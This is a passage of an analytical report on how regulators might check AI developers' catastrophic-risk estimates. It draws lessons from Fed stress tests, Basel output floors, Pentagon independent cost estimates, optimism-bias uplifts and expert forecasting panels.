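The largest banks must also run the Fed's scenario through their own models. This is a useful check because the bank and the Fed start from the same balance sheet and assume the same recession, so most of the gap between their results must come from differences between their models. The Fed compared its own models in the same way in December 2025, when it published the 2025 test's projections under both its existing models and its proposed replacements, according to its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability Proposals Q&As* (2025).

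In the European Union, by contrast, banks run the stress test with their own models, using a common scenario and detailed rules set by the European Banking Authority. Supervisors then challenge results that look too favourable. The advantages are that banks know their own loans better than any supervisor does, and that supervisors need fewer modellers. But the bank's figure is the starting point, and the supervisor has to find a reason to change it. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports have the same weakness, and METR, unlike a bank supervisor, cannot compel the developer to answer.

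### The output floor

A simpler protection limits how much a bank can gain from using its own model. Under the output floor in the final Basel III agreement of 2017, a bank's risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5% of what a standard method gives. If a bank's own models give 50 and the standard method gives 100, the bank has to use 72.5. If it must hold capital equal to 8% of risk-weighted assets, it needs 5.8, compared with 4 under its own models and 8 under the standard method.

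The floor removes the reward for extreme optimism, because this bank would still need 5.8 if its models gave 30. It would have no effect on a smaller understatement, such as reporting 75 when the honest figure was 95.

The floor applies to a bank's total, so the bank can also use a cautious estimate for some loans to offset a very low one for others. If two groups of loans are each worth 50 under the standard method, and the bank's models give 20 and 55, the total of 75 is above the floor, even though one estimate is only 40% of the standard figure.

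A capital floor can also affect banks that hold safe loans. If a bank's risk-weighted assets should be 50 but the floor is 72.5, the bank must hold capital against 72.5, so it can at first take on riskier loans without needing more capital.

The EU began applying the floor in 2025 at 50%, and the percentage rises in steps to 72.5% in 2030. At the 2026 level of 55%, the bank in the example would have to use 55. The UK has scheduled its version to start in January 2027. US law already stops large banks from using their own models to get below the standard method's requirement, which amounts to a floor of 100%.

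A floor is much cheaper to run than a stress test, but it needs a standard method, which doesn't yet exist for AI risk.

### Whether to publish the supervisor's model

For years, the Fed published banks' stress test results but kept much of the detail of its models confidential. Banks complained that their capital requirements jumped from year to year for reasons they couldn't examine. The Fed announced in December 2024 that it would open the models to comment, and a day later several trade groups sued it in a federal court in Ohio. Weinberger (2024) reported in *Banks Sue Fed in Challenge to How Stress Tests Are Conducted* that the groups hoped the Fed would fix the problem itself, but filed before a January deadline to keep their right to sue.

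In the lawsuit, the banks argued that a buffer is a rule, so the Fed has to invite public comment on how it calculates it. The Fed replied that a buffer is a supervisory tool, to which that requirement doesn't apply, Banking Dive reports. No court had ruled on this when the two sides asked for a pause in May 2025. According to Central Banking's *Fed agrees to unveil stress test models in transparency U-turn*, the Fed agreed to disclose its models by September 30. It published its proposals on October 24. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* quotes a statement by Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, regretting that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable".

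The Fed proposed to publish full documentation of the models each year, including their equations and assumptions, and to invite comment on the scenarios and on any major change to the models. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, sets out the main objection in *Federal Reserve Joins Banking Industry in Pausing Stress Test Lawsuit* (2025). It argues that a published test is weaker, less informative and easier to game, and gives a false sense of security.

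A developer can lower its official risk under a regulator's published model without making anyone safer. Suppose an AI regulator's model multiplies the failure rates of a developer's safeguards to estimate the share of attempts that get through. With two safeguards that fail 10% and 20% of the time, the estimate is 2%. Adding a cheap third safeguard that fails 30% of the time lowers the estimate to 0.6%, a 70% reduction. But if everyone who beats the strongest safeguard also beats the other two, 10% of attempts get through with or without the third.

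If the regulator had kept its model secret, the developer couldn't have targeted this weakness. But outsiders couldn't have told the regulator that it was wrong to assume that safeguards fail independently, so the mistake might have lasted for years. If a secret model made the opposite assumption, that safeguards fail together, a developer whose safeguards fail independently would face a risk estimate five times too high and have no way to find out why.

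Publication also causes delays. In February 2026, the Fed voted to keep banks' existing buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on its models. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026). He had opposed public comment on the models because he thought it would make the tests stagnate, and he called the freeze on buffers "at outdated levels" an example. That seems fair, although the delay may be shorter once the Fed is only consulting on changes. The Fed ran the 2026 test with largely unchanged models, and the results didn't affect any bank's requirement. The consultation on the 2026 scenarios also attracted little scrutiny. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* counts five responses.

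Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the Fed adopted the reforms on September 30, 2026 by six votes to one. The Fed will invite comments every year and base each buffer on the average of two years' results. 鲍 (Bao), in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, adds that the averaging starts in 2028 and that the Fed expects it and the other changes to cut the yearly swings in requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. Banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks, and the Fed will count the larger loss. That should make gaming the test somewhat harder, because a bank that arranges its trades to survive one shock may do badly in the other.

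Barr cast the only vote against the reforms and warned that they would significantly weaken the tests. According to Bao, Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at Better Markets, wants the Fed to stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it flexibly to find vulnerabilities and challenge banks' assumptions. On December 5, the Chinese financial site 中财网 (CFi) reported in *美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大* (2026) that the trade groups had decided to withdraw their lawsuit.

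An AI regulator could avoid part of this dispute by publishing its formula and the evidence for each input, while keeping the attacks it uses to test safeguards secret and replacing them regularly. Developers could then challenge the reasoning without being able to train their models on those attacks.

An AI regulator would need a much faster process than the Fed's, which took 21 months from announcement to final rule. A developer can release several generations of AI models in that time. Averaging two years' results would also be a bad idea, because they would describe different models.

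### When one model is wrong about everyone

If every bank relies on its own model, their mistakes will partly differ. But if the supervisor's model sets the requirement for all of them and underestimates losses on, say, commercial property, they can all hold too little capital against it. They also have a reason to buy more commercial property, which increases the losses the mistake can cause.

If five AI developers each have an independent 10% chance of overlooking a serious danger, the chance that all five overlook it is 1 in 100,000. If they all rely on one regulator's model with the same 10% chance of error, that chance rises to 10%. Shared errors matter for banks because an economy can usually cope with one bank failing but not with all of them failing together.

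For catastrophic AI risk, the chance that at least one developer overlooks the danger may matter more, since one developer's mistake could cause a catastrophe. With five independent models, that chance is 41%, compared with 10% under the shared model. So the usual objection to a single model is weaker for AI than for banking, although a shared mistake would still expose the world to five dangerous systems at once. The 41% assumes that developers are no more prone to error than the regulator, which is generous to them given how German banks behaved.

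Regulators can get most of the benefit of both arrangements by requiring developers to keep their own models and run the same scenario through them. If four developers all project far more harm than the regulator does, the regulator has probably missed something, because developers have little reason to exaggerate.

### What an AI regulator would need

A common scenario would be the easiest part to copy. For misuse, the regulator could specify that 20 skilled groups will make attempts over a year, how much money and time each has, and which competing models are freely available. In the worked example, this would settle whether to expect 10 attempts or 20. The developer's estimate would double to 0.002 events a year, narrowing the gap with the reviewer's 0.02 from twentyfold to tenfold.

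But the disagreement would end only because the regulator had stopped asking about it. The Fed's test estimates what would happen to banks in a severe recession, not how likely that recession is. An AI regulator could likewise set its limit per attempt. If it tolerated 0.005 events a year and assumed 20 attempts a year, the limit would be 1 success in 4,000 attempts. The developer's inputs give 1 in 10,000 and the reviewer's give 1 in 1,000, so their estimates would still fall on opposite sides of the limit, but they would be arguing only about safeguards and uplift, which people can test. Someone would still have to decide whether 20 attempts was a sensible number and review it as attackers changed.

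Standard data returns would be harder to design for AI developers than for banks. Banks broadly agree on what a loan is and when a borrower has missed a payment, but one developer might count every suspicious conversation as an attempt at misuse, while another counts every banned account. A developer that is good at detecting misuse would also report more of it and look more dangerous than a careless competitor. The regulator would therefore need common definitions, a standard set of test attacks and a legal right to the raw results.

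The regulator would also have to hire people who can build and maintain the model. The Fed's 2025 proposal takes up 98 pages of the Federal Register, not counting the separate model documentation, and lists 16 staff contacts, including economists, analysts and lawyers. An AI regulator would recruit from the same small group of specialists as AI developers, and the developers can usually pay more.

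Bank supervisors have a record of losses that people checking AI developers' risk figures lack and could not get by hiring more staff. If a bank estimates that each of 10,000 borrowers has a 1% chance of defaulting within a year, it should expect about 100 defaults, give or take about 20 if the borrowers default independently. If the true rate is 1.5%, about 150 will default, and the mistake will be fairly obvious within a year. Recessions make defaults cluster, so a supervisor actually needs several years of data or a comparison group, as in the German research. But banks have been recording defaults for decades. The Fed also bases its scenarios on the recessions since the Second World War, and it has data on how those affected unemployment and incomes.

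An AI regulator would have no past catastrophes to use in estimating the final step, from successful misuse of the model to mass harm. Pooling test results from every developer would help with the earlier steps, but estimates of uplift would still depend on trials and expert judgement.

As with the syndicated loans, regulators can compare firms' risk estimates without a record of losses, by giving every firm the same hypothetical portfolio. For AI, the regulator could describe an invented model in detail, including its test results, its safeguards and the people likely to misuse it, and ask every developer to estimate the risk. If one developer's estimate were ten times lower than everyone else's, the regulator would know whose assumptions to examine first. It could also check whether that developer was the closest to its own risk limit. Plosser and Santos could compare many loans, but there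 are only half a dozen leading developers, so a link between low estimates and closeness to the limit would be suggestive at best. A developer could also give a cautious estimate for the invented model and an optimistic one for its own, so the regulator would have to check that the developer had used the same assumptions for both.

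## Correcting for a record of optimism: cost estimates in large projects

There is no record of AI catastrophes to compare with developers' risk figures, but governments have decades of records on another kind of optimistic estimate, the budgets for large projects, which usually turn out too low. A government can get an independent estimate, or it can look up how far similar budgets fell short and add a matching percentage, called an optimism-bias uplift, to the new one.

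### The Pentagon's independent estimates

The US Army, Navy and Air Force have a reason to underestimate a weapon's cost, because a weapon that looks cheap is easier to get approved. The Pentagon's Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE) therefore makes a separate estimate, or reviews and approves one. CAPE answers to the Secretary of Defense, so it is independent of the service that wants the weapon, though it is still part of the department that buys it.

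Under the U.S. Code's *Independent cost estimate required before approval*, the official in charge can't approve a major weapon programme for full development or production without considering an estimate that CAPE has made or approved. The estimate must cover the weapon's whole life, including operation and support. CAPE's director can also demand any department records they consider necessary, including classified and proprietary ones. The office holds about 40,000 reports of what contractors spent, so its analysts can start from the actual cost of earlier ships and aircraft.

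The Department of Defense's *Cost Analysis Guidance and Procedures* (2024) sets out the usual timetable:

| Days before the cost review meeting | Step |
|---|---|
| 210 | The programme office tells CAPE that a decision is coming |
| 180 | By now, the programme office has handed over a draft description of the weapon |
| 165 | CAPE decides whether to make the estimate itself or review the service's |
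| 135 | CAPE comments on the description, and can reject it as too thin to cost |
| 45 | The programme office and the service show CAPE their draft estimates |
| 7 | The estimators may meet to compare methods, assumptions and results |

The shared description is important because two estimates can't be compared if one assumes 100 aircraft and the other 200.

If the estimates still differ, the U.S. Code allows CAPE's director to join the discussion of the discrepancy and comment on weaknesses in the method. CAPE then presents its figure to the official making the decision, and asks that official to have the service commit to fully funding the programme, at either its own figure or CAPE's. The official has to consider CAPE's estimate but doesn't have to use it.

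### Which estimate was closer

McNicol, Tyson and colleagues (2005), in *The Accuracy of Independent Estimates of the Procurement Costs of Major Systems*, compared both kinds of estimate with what weapons later cost. They started with 63 systems approved for full development between 1985 and 1998, but could find the data they needed for only 25. They adjusted the later costs for inflation, changes in the number bought, and improvements not planned at the start.

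For eight systems, the independent estimate was more than 10% above the service's, enough to make cost an issue when the programme came up for approval. This is how the two estimates turned out:

| | Too low by the 25% standard | Acceptable | Too high by the 25% standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service's estimate | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent estimate | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The independent estimators were therefore right to object in six cases and raised a false alarm in two. That is a good result, but eight programmes is a very small sample, and four of them had unusual histories, such as being cancelled during development.

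In the other 17 cases the estimates roughly agreed, and officials took this as a sign that the service's figure was realistic. It was realistic in 14 of those cases, but both estimates were much too low in two and much too high in one.

Opponents of a higher estimate often call it a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a programme that is given more money will spend it. McNicol and colleagues could hardly test this, as only one of the 25 programmes had its whole procurement budget based on the independent figure. They found no sign that this programme had been given too much money, and it still overran by 20% to 25%.

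Average cost growth fell from 30% to 16% after the Pentagon introduced independent estimates in the early 1970s. But 38% of the systems approved in 1993–97 had cost growth of more than 30%, almost the same share as before the reform. The Pentagon still had independent estimators in those years, but it enforced its policy on realistic budgets less strictly.

More recent figures look much better. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Effectiveness of the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation* (2023) compares programmes approved in the ten years before and the ten years after a 2009 reform that created CAPE in its present form. It reports median cost growth of 27% for the earlier programmes and 3% for the later ones. However, the department is defending its own office, and the newer programmes have had less time to go over budget. A median also doesn't show how large the worst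 overruns are. The Congressional Research Service (2024) cites a finding by government auditors that 14 of 35 selected programmes accounted for $50 billion in projected increases.

The median gap between CAPE's estimates and the services' fell from 6.9% to 2.1%, which the department also counts as a success. The services may have become more realistic, or estimators who share data and compare drafts may now be more likely to make the same mistakes. The second possibility is another reason for a reviewer of AI risk figures to record an estimate before reading the developer's report.

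### Reference class forecasting

An independent estimator who adds up the parts of a project can still be too optimistic, because projects go wrong in ways nobody anticipated. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once belonged to a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel and expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Someone asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team continued and took eight years to finish.

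The expert had known all this when making the first forecast, but hadn't used it. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, uses the story to explain reference class forecasting, which makes planners use such records systematically. It takes four steps:

1. Gather past projects similar to the new one. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, say that 20 to 30 are typically enough to start.
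2. Work out how far each went over its budget, and so how common overruns of each size are.
3. Choose an acceptable chance of exceeding the new budget.
4. Add the optimism-bias uplift that matches that chance.

The optimism-bias uplift is the percentage added to a cost estimate to bring the chance of exceeding the budget down to an acceptable level, p. It is the value of x for which F(x) = 1 − p, where F(x) is the share of past projects that overran their estimates by x or less. According to guidance that Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI wrote for the UK's Department for Transport in 2004, adding 15% to the estimated cost of a motorway leaves an even chance of exceeding the budget, and adding 32% reduces the chance to one in five. For a metro railway, the uplift needed for a one-in-five chance is 57%.

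Flyvbjerg gives these average overruns, after inflation:

| Type of project | Average overrun | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | 44.7% | 38.4 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 62.4 |
| Roads | 20.4% | 29.9 |

He found no improvement over 70 years. The standard deviations matter as much as the averages because they show how poorly an average predicts any single project.

### The Treasury's percentages

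The UK Treasury publishes ready-made percentages for bodies with no records of their own. These are the figures for construction and equipment costs in HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*:

| Type of project | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 2% | 24% |
| Non-standard buildings | 4% | 51% |
| Standard civil engineering | 3% | 44% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 6% | 66% |
| Equipment and development | 10% | 200% |

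The labels are misleading, because "upper" refers to the average overrun of past projects, measured from the outline business case, rather than the worst. Planners start with the upper figure and move towards the lower one, which is the target for a well-managed project by the time contracts are signed. They can reduce the figure only if they have clear evidence that they have dealt with a known cause of overruns, and someone independent should verify that evidence. The percentages come from a review of just 50 projects, 13 of them in non-standard civil engineering.

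The current guidance, HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), tells public bodies to base the adjustment on their own past forecasting errors if they can, and on the generic values if they can't. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) applies the 66% optimism-bias uplift to a £100 million project, which raises the estimated cost to £166 million. In this example, the planners then spend £10 million to prevent a problem that would have cost £30 million. The cost before the uplift rises to £110 million and the uplift falls from £66 million to £36 million, for a total of £146 million.

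### The Edinburgh tram

The first real project to use reference class forecasting was a planned tram route in Edinburgh called Line 2. The tram that opened in 2014 was part of a different route, Line 1a. Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram* gives the original budget for that route, from the airport to Newhaven, as £545 million. The city ran over budget and stopped the line short, at York Place. The Edinburgh Reporter's *Live breaking news Edinburgh tram inquiry report published today* (2023) gives the reported cost as £776.7 million and the public inquiry's best estimate as £835.7 million. The inquiry's figure is higher partly because the council had charged some costs to other budgets.

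Adding the 57% for rail to the whole £545 million would have given an adjusted budget of £856 million, slightly more than the shortened line cost. This comparison makes the method look better than it should, since the £545 million was the total money available and probably already included some allowance for risk. The council later finished the route to Newhaven for another £207.3 million, according to The Herald's *Edinburgh tram inquiry reveals litany of avoidable failures*. The full route therefore cost about £1.04 billion, ignoring inflation between the two stages, which is more than even the adjusted budget.

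Flyvbjerg and Budzier, who reviewed the planning for the inquiry, found that in 2005 the project team had claimed to be more than 95% certain of staying within the available funding. Other data the planners had at the time suggested a 20% chance of exceeding it, at least four times the risk implied by the team's claim. That would have been a useful warning, but a council might well have accepted the risk and gone ahead.

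Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the overrun at 52% after inflation, well below the 143% at which an overrun counted as an outlier in their data on 63 light rail projects. The team had expected its contracts to pass much of the risk to the builders, but nobody had tested that arrangement. Flyvbjerg and Budzier therefore distrust planners who argue that their project needs a smaller correction because it is better run than earlier ones. A developer that asks for a smaller correction because of a new, untested safeguard deserves the same suspicion.

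### Whether optimism causes the overruns

The construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argue that figures like Flyvbjerg's measure overruns from too early a baseline, and that overruns result more from changes in a project's scope than from bias or deception. If a city budgets for 10 kilometres of track and then decides to build 15, much of the extra cost comes from the added track rather than from a forecasting error.

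Flyvbjerg replies that the right baseline is the budget at the time of the decision to build, because decision-makers relied on that figure. Most projects change along the way, so a realistic budget should allow for changes. He also argues that honest errors would make estimates too high about as often as too low, and would shrink as methods improved, neither of which has happened.

That last argument is weaker than it looks. Even if every estimator were unbiased, changes in scope would push costs mostly upwards, because projects tend to grow. The way governments choose projects would have the same effect, because they are more likely to approve projects with underestimated costs.

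Pentagon analysts tried to remove the effect of changes in scope and measured from a later stage, when designers had settled many of the weapon's main features. Of 138 weapon systems, 40 still exceeded their cost estimates by at least 25%, and only seven cost at least 25% less than estimated. Changes in scope therefore don't seem to explain all of the overruns, although these data can't separate optimism from deliberate understatement or from the effect of choosing projects whose costs were underestimated.

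### Promoters who know the percentage

Someone setting a budget may not need to know why past projects overran if the next project behaves like them. But the cause matters a great deal if promoters understate costs deliberately, because they can respond to the correction by lowering their estimates. Suppose a promoter expects a project to cost £100 million and knows that the Treasury will add 66%. The promoter can submit an estimate of £60 million, which the Treasury will raise to £99.6 million, and the project will look no more expensive than it would have without the correction. A competitor who honestly submits £100 million will appear to need £166 million.

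If many promoters do this, recorded overruns will rise, the Treasury will have to increase its percentages, and honest estimates will look even worse. Basing the percentage on each body's own record helps, since a body that understates its costs will face a larger correction next time. But a big project can take ten years, and by then the people who gained from the low estimate may have left. A government can also have someone other than the promoter make the first estimate, or at least check how the promoter made theirs.

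An AI developer could offset a correction for optimism much faster than the planners of a large project could. If a regulator multiplied every risk figure by 5, the developer could divide its own figure by 5 by changing one assumption about its safeguards.

### What record could justify a factor of 5

In the worked example, the developer's figure of 0.001 events a year would have to be multiplied by 5, an optimism-bias uplift of 400%, to reach the tolerance of 0.005. The largest uplift in the Treasury's table, 200%, would only triple the figure to 0.003, which is still acceptable. But estimates of small probabilities can be wrong by much larger factors than budgets, so we can't infer the right factor from construction records.

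The right record would be a set of past risk figures for similar dangers, each with a good later measurement of the true risk. If the true risk was more than five times the stated figure in six of 30 cases, multiplying a new figure by five would leave about a 20% chance of understating the true risk. Nobody has such a record for AI, and the nearest substitutes all have serious problems.

One substitute is developers' past forecasts of what their models would be able to do. Anthropic has admitted that it noticed a significant acceleration in its research only after it happened, which suggests that developers can be too slow to expect new capabilities. But reviewers can't convert a forecast that is two years late into a multiplier for a risk figure. Developers' forecasts may also overstate capabilities, because a company raising money has a reason to exaggerate what its next model will do.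 A developer assessing a finished model can test many of its abilities directly, so errors in forecasting them may have little to do with errors in the risk figure.

Another is the set of ratings that developers later revised, such as Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" for misalignment. These are at least statements about risk, but they are words, so nobody can calculate a ratio from them. The later rating also covered more capable models, so it could be higher without the earlier one having been wrong, just as a building project costs more if it is enlarged. To separate errors in the earlier rating from changes in the models, the developer would have to re-rate the earlier models using what it knows now, just as the Pentagon's analysts recalculate costs for the number of weapons originally planned. Even then, the developer's opinion would only be compared with another of its own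 opinions. Using revisions this way would also penalise developers that admit mistakes and make any developer that never revised a rating appear to have a perfect record.

Nuclear power offers a comparison between a predicted rate of disaster and actual disasters. At WASH-1400's rate of 1 in 20,000 a year, about 15,000 reactor-years should have produced 0.75 core melts. The ratio depends on how we count what happened:

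| What is counted | Number | Ratio to prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents, leaving out Chernobyl | 2 | 2.7 |
| All accidents | 3 | 4 |
| Melted reactors, including three at Fukushima | 5 | 6.7 |

A factor of 5 is in the middle of this range, but that is weak evidence for it. Even if three is the right count, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 0.8 to 12. Operators also changed their plants after each accident, so the risk didn't stay the same.

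The larger problem is that all those reactor-years test only one forecast, so they give a single ratio. We need a distribution of ratios to choose an acceptable chance of being wrong. Even with the few rockets and spacecraft for which engineers have made similar comparisons, the class has far fewer than 20 to 30 cases. Those cases also come to mind partly because some failed so badly, so they may exaggerate how optimistic risk estimates usually are.

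For now, a factor of 5 can't be defended as a measured correction, but a reviewer can still use it as a test by asking whether the developer has given any reason to think its figure isn't five times too low. The reviewer should also avoid counting the same error twice. If tests show that the two safeguards fail together, correcting that mistake alone raises the developer's estimate to 0.005. Multiplying that by 5 would give 0.025, even though the factor was partly meant to cover mistakes like this one.

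Yearly outside reviews of the inputs to risk figures would eventually provide a better record if each developer wrote down its forecasts before release. Several developers doing this for several models each could produce 30 comparisons per input within a few years.

Even moderate errors would matter. If the true value of each input were typically 1.7 times the developer's forecast, the three errors together would make the risk figure about five times too low. An error of that size in each input is close to the Treasury's 66% adjustment for an unusual civil engineering project.

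## Asking forecasters and expert panels for their own estimate

Developers have no track record of risk figures that a checker could use to calculate a correction, but some forecasters have a good track record on other questions. A checker can ask a panel of these forecasters, along with specialists in the relevant danger, for their own estimate. The panel doesn't need a formal risk model and can answer within weeks.

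The panels in this section estimated the danger from AI in general. None of them re-estimated a particular developer's risk figure, and no other well-known panel seems to have done so.

### How to run a panel

The organiser should:

1. Define the event and the period, so that a stranger could later decide whether the event had happened.
2. Recruit the members and publish the criteria for choosing them.
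3. Give every member the same evidence.
4. Collect private estimates, with reasons.
5. Let members read and question one another's reasons.
6. Collect a second set of private estimates.
7. Pool them by a rule chosen before anyone saw the answers.

Asking twice, with a discussion in between, is the core of the Delphi method that SaferAI used for its risk models.

Experts' estimates depend heavily on how the event is defined, so a newspaper could report very different figures as the chance of an AI disaster by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute studies how to make forecasts more accurate and regularly surveys experts on AI. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity, the median was 1% if AI advanced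 slowly and 5% if it advanced rapidly.

The developer's figure in the worked example is hard for a panel to estimate because it counts only attacks that succeed because of the model. Even after an attack, nobody could be sure that the attackers would have failed without the model. The organiser could ask for the chance of a catastrophic attack if the developer releases the model and the chance if it doesn't, then subtract. But a member who answers 1.1% and 1.0% is claiming more precision than anyone has, so the organiser should also ask about the separate inputs.

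The evidence should include both the developer's report and outside criticism of it. In the first round, the organiser can show the developer's figure of 1 in 1,000 to a random half of the panel members. If that half's answers are much closer to the figure than the other half's, the figure is influencing them.

Even careful researchers can get the wording wrong. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. It then reported the answers as the probabilities of those scenarios. But a forecaster who was certain that progress would be borderline might expect 40% of the panel to choose "rapid" without thinking that scenario had a 40% chance of happening. Critics pointed this out in the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute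 corrected its report.

### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within about two years. In 2022 the institute gave them much longer-range questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to humanity.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that participants first made their own forecasts, then joined online groups that at first kept superforecasters and experts apart. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The institute offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast.

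According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe, including extinction, the medians were 20% and 9%. The groups disagreed most about AI. Superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

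The two groups then argued for months and barely changed their estimates. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025) suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect events to prove them wrong soon. As support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

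Some participants had more mundane explanations. One recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another wanted calls instead of comment threads. The tournament is therefore weak evidence that discussion can't change minds, although a later structured debate between sceptics and people concerned about AI hardly changed either side's views.

Participants who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear and biological risks. Part of each estimate may therefore reflect how dangerous a person thinks the world is in general. A panel organiser could also ask members about a few better-understood dangers to see who gives high or low estimates for everything.

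### Forecasts of biological risk

Forecasts are more useful to a checker when they depend on something the checker can measure. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They then estimated it again for various AI capabilities and precautions. These are some of the experts' median answers:

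| Situation | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

If these answers are right, precautions would remove most of the extra risk. A developer couldn't take credit for all of that reduction, because it controls its own safeguards but not the companies that sell DNA.

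Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model already matched them in April 2025, when the institute and the research group SecureBio ran the test. The participants had therefore assumed weaker AI than already existed when they gave their baseline of 0.3%, and their conditional answers implied a figure closer to 1.5%.

But people may not update as they say they will. Later in 2025 the institute asked another group about a similar outbreak in 2028, and the median was again 0.3%. This group included different people, and the new definition also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Still, if experts had really thought that passing the virology test made an epidemic five times as likely, the new baseline should probably have been higher. Perhaps many hadn't heard about o3's result, or had decided that the test mattered less than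 they had thought.

That later group consisted of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had them predict the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues before they came out. These were the median forecasts of how many novices would complete all three core tasks:

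| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners. However, the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant, and this was only one trial.

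Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. In the first round, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. Parry and colleagues found that estimates were much closer together in the second round. But the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so we can't tell how much of the agreement came from the evidence and how much from conformity.

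### The continuing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly to track how their views change. *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from industry and think tanks, as well as from 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The most recent risk estimates come from Wave 9, in May and June 2026, because Wave 10, reported in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered AI's benefits.

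In September 2026 the institute also launched an automated version that puts similar questions to four leading AI models and takes the median. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives its results beside LEAP's. The table shows the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
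| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, no condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Median of four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The institute summarises the effect of rapid progress as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold, and 2030 is the most relevant date for a decision about a current model.

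AI models can answer far more questions than people can, and a checker could repeat the questions whenever a developer released something new. The models are also good forecasters now. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but not by a statistically significant margin. However, all four models in the institute's automated panel came from OpenAI or Anthropic, which makes them an odd choice for checking either company's risk figure.

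### How forecasts about AI turned out

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that have since resolved. One was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across this question and three about benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The four questions were closely related, so the results are more like one large surprise than four separate ones.

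LEAP's forecasts went out of date even faster. One question was about AI's time horizon on software tasks at an 80% success rate, instead of the usual 50%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected this horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos before the survey closed in May.

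Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists more examples. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, adds that top human and AI forecasters that summer still gave only a 5% chance of this happening during the year. Todd, who is on the LEAP panel, had given a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027.

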